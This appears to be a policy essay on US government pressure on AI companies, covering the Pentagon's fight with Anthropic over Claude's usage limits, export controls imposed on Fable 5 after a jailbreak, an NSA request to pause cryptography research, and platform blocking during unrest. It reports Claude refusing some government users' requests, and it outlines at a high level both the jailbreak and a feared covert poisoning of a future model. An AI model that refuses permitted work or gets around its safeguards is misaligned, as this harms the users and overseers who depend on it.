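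The answer probably depends on what the government orders. Anthropic's two limits were terms in a contract, and the company could not technically enforce them on Claude Gov. An order to supply the same model without those terms would require no engineering, which makes it the more plausible use of the Act. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government might reply that a defence law would be of little use if sellers could avoid it through their own terms.

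An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend. Companies may reject orders for items they do not supply, and a model with different behaviour is arguably a new product. Anthropic could also argue that its training choices are protected speech, though the law on this is unsettled.

Unlike an ultimatum in a meeting, a formal order under the Act would still have given Anthropic something it could challenge in court before deciding whether to comply.

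### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that allow officials to exclude a supplier. A 2010 statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a technology product to disrupt its use. Companies must bring challenges under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

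Lin, the California judge, suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the 2010 designation on 26 March. She did not require the department to use Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law but expedited the case.

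Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, favoured Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael had written that Anthropic's risk grew when it began engaging in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that officials should have given the company notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a security risk, because it could have corrected a basic error. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the department has installed it.

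In her view, the 2010 law was about covert sabotage, and a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. Officials had also skipped steps the law requires. They never told Congress which milder measures they had considered. Michael assessed the risk while he was negotiating with the company, although the rules give that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost on one point, its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

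On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and Claude had more than once refused government users' requests. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

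On free speech, the majority concluded that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a term officials considered essential, not because of its advocacy. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning at length. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department awarded it a large contract, and officials kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. They acted only when he rejected the term. The majority also found it fair to notify the company promptly afterwards and let it contest the decision. The 2018 law allows officials to delay notice when national security is urgent.

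Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free speech claim. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The judges disagreed partly because the statutes differ, but they also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin noted that the refusals in the record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation arose from a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and before the penalties Amodei told the department that the company had no objection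 to it.

The timing cannot settle why officials acted, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a final refusal and a public criticism. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it supports Lin, because Michael listed the company's behaviour in the press among his reasons. The breadth of the president's ban also looks like punishment, since stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude does nothing to protect a weapon. But a buyer worried about refusals might well have wanted to exclude the company from military work without any wish to punish it.

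On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nothing suggests hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

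For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling lifts the wider bans, so civilian agencies may use Claude and defence contractors may use it in their non-defence work. The export controls of June 2026 were a separate measure.

### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work, and it soon published some of the wording, which lets the department use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI also named limits much like Anthropic's: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. But the weapons clause applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control, so it added little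 to the government's own rules. After criticism, OpenAI announced an additional clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI said it would rely on more than the contract. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, it would keep control of its safety filters, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company kept more technical control over a system in use than Anthropic had. Its filters could in principle block a request during an operation, whereas Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Gov cannot intervene and sends no reports to the company. The department accepted OpenAI's arrangement while objecting that Anthropic wanted a veto.

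The other two suppliers are xAI and Google. In February, news outlets reported that xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April. Those terms reportedly included a statement that its models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Neither company appears to have published its contract, so these reports are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own text. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

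### The government's argument

Trump and Hegseth started from the principle that elected officials are accountable for war. Voters can remove a president who fights badly but not a software company's chief executive. Amodei accepted the principle, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but he disputed the conclusion they drew from it. A president's authority over how troops fight does not obviously include a right to use any company's product on the president's terms.

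The argument for lifting the limits also rests on the premise that the law already restricts what the military may do. Hegseth demanded access only for lawful purposes, and a company that adds its own limits is in effect writing extra law for the armed forces. This is a serious objection, especially if every supplier adds a different list. But the department's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. The main US rule on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, is also a department directive that a Secretary can rewrite without asking Congress.

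Finally, officials argued that a supplier should not hold a veto in combat. Their best evidence is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he says Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Nobody defending a city from missiles should have to wait for a vendor's approval. Anthropic had offered the exception to loosen its policy, and Lin found no evidence that it wanted any other role in operations. But requiring a call was a badly designed safeguard, and it made the government's fear more credible.

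### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case started from a seller's freedom to set terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable. Both courts accepted that either side could end the contract. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not require it to continue the contract. The court dispute was over what else the government could do to a company that refused its terms. Officials could have ended the contract in the usual way, which would have protected the military from the limits with much less harm to everyone.

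The company also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the two uses. Amodei told Michael that the model could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. At the May hearing, Katsas used unreliability as an argument against the company, citing a "concern that the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". But unpredictability is a better reason to keep a model from firing weapons than to remove limits on its use. The company's argument is also temporary, because models improve and the department, which tests each version itself, may come to know more about their military performance than Anthropic does.

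Anthropic's argument that the law lags behind the technology will last longer. Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". US agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. Until recently nobody had enough analysts to read it all, but a model can combine millions of records into a profile of each person. Each step might be lawful, so a clause permitting all lawful uses would permit the entire process. Closing that gap is Congress's job, as the government would say, but Anthropic's refusal did not stop Congress from legislating or the department from buying a rival's model.

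### Refusing to sell and controlling what is already sold

In much of its argument, the Pentagon treated Anthropic's refusal to lift its usage limits as if the company had interfered with a product already in use. Such interference can leave soldiers without something they depend on, whereas declining a contract leaves the customer where it was.

Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter a Claude Gov model after delivery or see the department's prompts. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. Government lawyers eventually stopped defending the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin thought this risk applied to many software suppliers.

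The D.C. Circuit majority still had a point, because a supplier can control a model's behaviour before delivering it. Refusals that come from training remain wherever the customer installs the model. If a refusal first appeared in combat, it would matter little that the company could no longer control the model. The best protection is for the provider to disclose such limits before the sale and for the customer to test for them, as the department was already doing. A provider that wants to keep limits should also promise not to add any secretly and help the customer move to another supplier in good time.

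Officials were inconsistent about this risk. Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, while Michael was describing the company as hostile. Lin also cited reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

### Whether a live war changes the answer

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after the deadline, and the fighting influenced the D.C. Circuit's first decision. In April the judges refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give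 Trump a Victory over Anthropic* agrees with the court's caution but questions its premise, since a court can suspend a penalty without forcing the military to use Claude.

Lin accepted that courts owe officials deference on national security, but she asked for evidence of urgency and found none. Her order had blocked the designation for five months, and the government could not point to any resulting harm. She added that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". Her approach seems better suited to a dispute like this, because little of what the department wanted stemmed from the war. Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy dates from January and covers every AI contract, in peace as well as war.

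War strengthens the government's case for keeping access to a model. If commanders depend on the model, its maker should not withdraw it in the middle of a campaign, and Amodei had offered an orderly transition. The case for new permissions is weaker. An urgent mission might justify an exception to a limit, but Lin's account of the evidence includes no military operation that either limit had stopped. An unreliable model's mistakes also do more harm when there are real targets to hit.

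### What the public thinks

In an April 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, 77 percent were at least somewhat concerned about the federal government pressing technology companies for unrestricted access to their products for mass surveillance (Calvert, 2026, *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?*). Seventy-five percent were concerned about officials pressing social media companies to suppress certain views.

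The result shows that the surveillance limit addresses a common worry, but it is weaker evidence about the dispute itself. The question mentioned both pressure and mass surveillance, which few people like, and the total includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned. FIRE had also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. These figures do not cover autonomous weapons, or whether a company should be able to set limits that the military rejects.

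## Safety as a reason to withhold a model

While the Pentagon was demanding fewer limits on Claude, other parts of the Trump administration wanted tighter limits on who could use the newest American models, because they considered the models dangerous. An official who argues this way relies on four premises:

- The danger is real: the model would help people do serious harm that they could not do as easily with the tools they already have.
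- The government knows something about the danger that the provider does not.
- The step that the official asks for would reduce the danger.
- No milder step would do.

People who make the argument often skip the premise about knowledge. A provider has usually tested its model for months, so an official's warning gives it a new reason to act only if the official has information the provider lacks, such as intelligence about a planned attack. If the provider knows the risk but ignores it because it profits from the release, that is a good reason to create a regulator with legal powers, but it gives the provider little reason to defer to an official who has none. The premise about milder steps resembles the necessity requirement in the three-part test, though a provider can apply it without deciding any legal question.

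### The request to limit Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave access only to selected organisations. Soon afterwards the White House asked Anthropic not to widen that access, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials reportedly feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers and the US government at once. This second concern was about the government's own access as a customer, not about safety.

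The White House had no legal power to block a model's release and had set no threshold for when it would try. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, thought Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that doing so would have worsened its relationship with an administration it was already fighting in court. He doubted that companies alone should decide who gets abilities like these, so he did not object to government involvement as such.

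The danger was real. Anthropic had restricted the model before anyone asked, and National Security Agency (NSA) staff who tested it were reportedly impressed by how fast it searched for security flaws. It is less clear whether the request reduced the danger. Each organisation with access adds a risk of misuse, but a company without access cannot use the model to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker does. Officials offered no public evidence of how they weighed these risks. It is also unclear whether or when the request lapsed, because events in June overtook it.

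### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic did release Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to keep users away from its most dangerous cybersecurity abilities. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the export control directive that led to the shutdown, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, wherever they were. The ban could apply to foreign employees working in the United States because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

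Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Free Press Journal explained that the company could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it cut off everyone.

The best account of the evidence is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter and described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that someone had found a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

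Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and officials do not appear to have published their own version. But the government could easily have contradicted some of Anthropic's claims if they were false. According to the company, American and British government testers and others had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, and that no provider can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

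The government knew something Anthropic did not, but only because Amazon had told it. Amazon's researchers had found the method, as Anthropic later confirmed in a statement carried by MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had followed Mythos closely because large banks planned to use it. Officials could have given Anthropic the same information by forwarding Amazon's report.

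The ban was also badly matched to the danger. An American criminal can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and a hospital in Canada needs to find its security flaws as much as one in Ohio does. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". If rival models could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 achieved little.

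The best defence of the directive is that officials had to act before they were sure, because an attack on a water system could not be undone and a withdrawn model could be restored in a day. If the narrow jailbreak had led to a universal one, hundreds of millions of people would already have had access to the model. That risk would justify a pause while engineers studied Amazon's report, but they would hardly have needed eighteen days.

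Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. It authorised a limited return of Mythos 5 a few days before the end of June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 no longer required a licence. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July.

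After Fable 5 returned, a wider filter would send some routine coding and debugging to the older Opus 4.8, along with requests that looked dangerous, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. Ordinary programmers therefore got a weaker model for part of their work, but a wider filter is a much milder measure than withdrawal, and officials could have asked for it on 12 June.

Mythos 5 became available again only to US organisations. Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government before offering the model to more American and foreign partners. So Lutnick's letter ended the legal control, but officials kept an informal say over who could use Mythos, much as they had in the spring.

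The June directive was an order, so Anthropic could in principle have contested it. But the 2018 export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the eighteen days the controls lasted. Anthropic complied, called the directive a misunderstanding and negotiated.

### OpenAI's staged release

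OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. On 26 June it announced that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it would begin with a small group of trusted partners, and it had told officials who they were. Officials could therefore review each customer, and perhaps object to one, before the public had access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his post about it with "Bad news" and explained that the company had planned to offer the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

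These details come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress article by Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the liberal think tank. No statute required OpenAI to agree. Altman's post implies that the company had judged the model ready for the public, and the government did not publicly identify a flaw in it.

Even so, the government had a better case than against Fable 5. Officials who ask for a short delay to test a model need a good reason to look for dangers, but they do not have to know of a specific one already. Mythos was reason enough. No user lost a service they already relied on, OpenAI told the public at once who had asked for the delay, and the restriction ended within two weeks.

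OpenAI may not have agreed freely. Conner argues that it must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic, and he is surely right that a request is hard to refuse two weeks after the government has shut down a competitor's model, even if officials do not mention the export controls.

OpenAI restricted its next major model, Astra, more narrowly. At the start of September it announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would release the model broadly but initially limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). People who wanted help with a tax return or a biology essay could use Astra as normal, whereas the GPT-5.6 preview and the June directive had shut them out along with hackers.

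A provider that can separate a model's dangerous abilities from the rest in this way has a good answer to officials who ask it to withhold the whole model. But that answer depends on the safeguards holding, and the government could cite the Fable 5 jailbreak as a reason to doubt them.

### A framework that the public cannot read

On 2 June, ten days before the directive against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that led to a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models. The order specified that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

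The Center for American Progress article defines a covered model as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones available. This standard rises as the technology advances, so a model covered this year may not be covered next year, even if it has not changed.

An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot by itself impose duties on private companies, so the framework has little formal force. The public does not know what evidence officials need to request a delay, how long a delay can last, or what a company can do if it disagrees. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for information. Officials may have good reason to keep the security tests secret, since an attacker could learn from them, but publishing a time limit or an appeals procedure would not help one.

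Later reporting suggests that the government's reviews extend beyond a few famous cases. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which he did not name. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but could not fully explain why officials keep the reviews quiet.

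### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA's request about cryptography, which became public in December, went further than earlier requests because it concerned what companies could study, even in private. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic curves, two families of methods that a large quantum computer could break. The US standards institute NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics.

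In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI testing unreleased models separately discovered weaknesses in some existing encryption methods and told the government. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The agency called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Officials added that the threat was not immediate (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

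The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. A Reuters report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also named Google. Its two anonymous sources said that all three companies had paused, Google in November and Anthropic from October. VandeHei was not sure that all of them had.

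According to the same Reuters sources, the NSA is also considering rules that would:

- require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry;
- give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results;
- limit what commercial users of AI models can do to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. The pause itself appears to rest on requests alone.

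On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that confirmed the weaknesses but announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

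The evidence of danger is stronger here than in any of the earlier cases. The companies that found the weaknesses, the NSA and British officials all confirm the danger. After a private briefing, Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare handles a large share of web traffic, urged people not to underestimate the danger. Although the companies understand the mathematics, the NSA plausibly knows which government secrets depend on the weak methods, which the companies do not. The agency also warned in its advisory that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

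It is much less clear that a pause reduces the danger. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and China cannot steal results that nobody has found yet. But the weaknesses are facts about mathematics, so a laboratory in another country can find them too. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the agency's own arguments also counts against a long pause. One Reuters source said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of Anthropic's lead in this field.

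Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the theory of cryptography, addressed the request for milder steps. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separates caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She supports close coordination between companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks researchers should give operators time to fix a system before revealing how to break it. But people trust an encryption method because experts have spent years failing to break it. If research stops, that trust has less to rest on, while adversaries can continue. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Fortune disclosed this beside her article.)

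Her argument applies especially to the new methods that organisations are rushing to adopt. In July Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Mythos to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in use. Without that kind of research, companies might build HAWK into their products and learn about the flaw only when an attacker exploited it. The NSA's request would be easier to defend if it covered only attacks on the old methods and expired once the most important systems had moved to the new ones.

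The joint statement included Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It was odd for the two companies to endorse this if both had paused their own research, and doing so may have been as close as they wanted to come to objecting publicly. Altman took a different line the next day, saying on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

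### Working attacks and unwelcome facts

All of these cases involved abilities that can cause harm directly. A program that a model writes to break into a hospital's network works regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Relatively few people have a legitimate need for such a program, and a provider can often identify them, as OpenAI did with Astra's trusted testers.

Governments also use the language of safety about news, criticism and rumour. The premises are much harder to establish there:

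- Information usually does harm only through what people decide to do after reading it. Many of them will use it to protect themselves.
- Officials may know that a report is false, but they have no special knowledge of whether a criticism is fair, and they are often the people being criticised.
- Newspapers, websites and other chatbots will still carry the information, so removing it from one model achieves little.
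- A provider can correct a false claim or add a link to the official account, which is nearly always milder than withholding an answer.

In their December warnings, Anthropic and OpenAI told the public that the cryptographic weaknesses existed but kept the methods secret. A chatbot can follow the same rule by answering every question about the news while refusing to help construct an attack. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement on 2 December, and a government worried about panic could have asked chatbots to stop discussing the weaknesses. That would have seriously harmed anyone responsible for an old computer system, who needed to know that it was time to replace its encryption.

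Some requests have both legitimate and harmful uses. The Fable 5 jailbreak involved asking a model to find and fix flaws in a codebase. Defenders do this every day, but attackers also need to find flaws. Similarly, a proof that an encryption method is weak is a scientific result that also gives an attacker most of what they need to break it. In cases like these, it makes sense to ask how much more work an attacker would have to do to cause harm once they had the model's answer, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere.

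Safety powers can also give officials influence over information. The Center for American Progress article suggests that the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of approving its release. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but notes that the administration has issued an order against "woke AI" and tried to punish critics. Such a demand would probably be unlawful under NRA v. Vullo, but a company waiting for permission to launch a product worth billions might still comply quietly.

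### Licensing without a law

Many critics of the administration accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a model. Conner writes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He objects that the executive branch now decides which models companies may release, when, and to whom, which amounts to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. The executive order disclaimed any such system. Each step since has been a request, an order against one company or an unpublished document, so a company that officials turn down has no published standard to cite in its defence.

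Conner warns, for example, that officials could secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, and exclude its Democratic counterpart. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, is also concerned, and described the spring request on Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

Defenders can point out that the companies wanted the government involved. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses themselves. Earlier in June, before the dispute over Fable 5, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's deployment when outside assessors find unacceptable risks. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. Even VandeHei, who described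 a secret regime, judged the handling of the encryption discoveries to be "smart, proactive thinking". Congress had also passed no law for officials to use instead, and they had to respond to Mythos before it could pass one.

This is a good defence of sharing information and testing models together, but not of everything officials did. In its statement complying with the June directive, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and added that the directive met none of those conditions. Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case", which falls well short of endorsing government approval for every model. Companies also cannot consent on behalf of others who are harmed, such as Fable 5's foreign customers or the non-American cryptographers who, according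 to Reuters, might lose access to their own work if the NSA classified it.

Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that the country needs an agency with enough technical skill to examine how companies test their models. She would also stop treating public release as the main checkpoint, because companies under pressure to launch will rush any test that delays it. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to sell them. The cryptographic discoveries support her proposal, since they came from models that neither company had released.

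## Unrest: complying locally or being blocked

A government facing riots can usually block an AI provider that refuses its requests. The telecoms regulator tells internet companies to block the service, and most of them obey within hours. The provider then has to choose between offering a chatbot that leaves some things out and having its service blocked.

Governments often carry out this threat. The digital rights group Access Now keeps the best-known count of internet shutdowns, counting blocks on single platforms as well as total blackouts. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, but 64 shutdowns in 19 countries happened during protests or political instability. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish shutdown orders,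 authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of these.

The total includes 94 blocks on particular platforms, up from 58 two years earlier. When protests broke out in Togo in June 2025, the authorities blocked Facebook, YouTube, Telegram, Signal and the search engine DuckDuckGo, some for up to three months. In February 2026 Gabon's media regulator suspended social networks during cost-of-living protests to stop the "spread of false information", according to the Internet Society's *Service blocking*. Some of the increase may reflect better monitoring. The Internet Society (2026), which keeps a separate count, finds it increasingly hard to distinguish deliberate disruptions from other outages.

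### The case for staying

Twitter made the best-known defence of partial compliance on 13 May 2023, the day before Turkey's presidential election, when it announced that it had restricted some content there "in response to legal process and to ensure Twitter remains available". JURIST's *Türkiye users’ access to Twitter restricted ahead of presidential election* (2023) reports that Twitter had told the account holders and that the posts remained visible in other countries. The blocked accounts included those of Muhammed Yakut, a businessman who had accused people close to the government of corruption, and Cevheri Güven, an exiled journalist.

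Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, told a critic that the choice was to have "Twitter throttled in its entirety or limit access to some tweets", and argued that the company was at least being open about it (Fortune, 2023). Two days later Twitter said that the government had repeatedly threatened to slow the service, and that the company had acted on four accounts and 409 tweets named in court orders. The threat was believable because that February, two days after earthquakes that killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, the authorities had restricted Twitter for about half a day while survivors were using it to call for help.

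Musk's defence works only if the government really intends to block the service and would leave it alone if the company complied. People must also lose less from the missing material than they would from a block, and the concession must not lead to bigger ones.

An AI provider could make a stronger case for complying locally than Twitter did. During unrest, people ask chatbots how to treat tear gas exposure, what police are allowed to do during an arrest, and whether the hospital across town is open. A provider that agrees to withhold answers on one disputed subject can keep answering these questions. If it refuses and the government blocks it, many users will switch to a chatbot the government tolerates, which may omit far more.

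But the amount of material withheld is a poor measure of the harm. The 409 tweets were a tiny fraction of what Turks posted that week, yet some came from critics of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who faced an election the next day. He fell just short of a majority and won the run-off two weeks later. Nobody can know whether the hidden posts would have mattered, though the government presumably thought they might, since it threatened to block the entire network over them.

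Compliance also preserves access only if the government leaves the network running. Iran responded to mass protests in January 2026 with a national internet blackout, and Uganda's regulator suspended internet access two days before an election that month. Changing a chatbot's answers would not have kept it available in either country.

### Nigeria's seven months without Twitter

Nigeria blocked Twitter because the company had enforced its own rules. In June 2021 Twitter deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari warned separatists in the south-east that the government would treat them "in the language they understand". Some readers took it as a threat of genocide, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group (EFF (2022)). Within days the government told internet providers to cut off Twitter. Officials already had reasons to dislike Twitter, since activists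 had used it the year before to organise the country's largest protests in a decade, against police brutality.

The block lasted seven months and ended in January 2022, after Twitter made concessions. According to the government, these included registering a local company, appointing a representative and paying Nigerian taxes. A government can arrest a local company's staff and seize its assets, so registering one is a larger concession than deleting some posts.

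Six months later, on 14 July 2022, the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), then a union of fifteen countries, ruled on a case brought by five Nigerian organisations and four journalists. It found that the block had violated their freedom of expression, according to *Judgment*, published by Media Defence, the legal charity that represented them. The suspension failed the first condition of the three-part test because no Nigerian law had authorised it. The court ordered Nigeria to bring its law into line with human rights standards and not to block the platform again.

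Techdirt's *West African Court Says Nigerian Government's Seven-Month Twitter Ban Was Unlawful* argued that the ruling would make future censorship easier to contest. That is plausible, but the plaintiffs won only after the ban had ended. A company deciding whether to comply cannot expect a court to restore its service within a month of being blocked.

### What compliance has bought in India

X's record in India suggests that giving in does not make governments more reasonable. Between January and June 2025 the company, formerly Twitter, received 29,118 government requests to remove content and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91 percent, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X gave these figures to an appeal court because a judge had concluded that it intended to defy Indian law. The 2,477 refusals evidently influenced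 the judge more than the much larger number of concessions.

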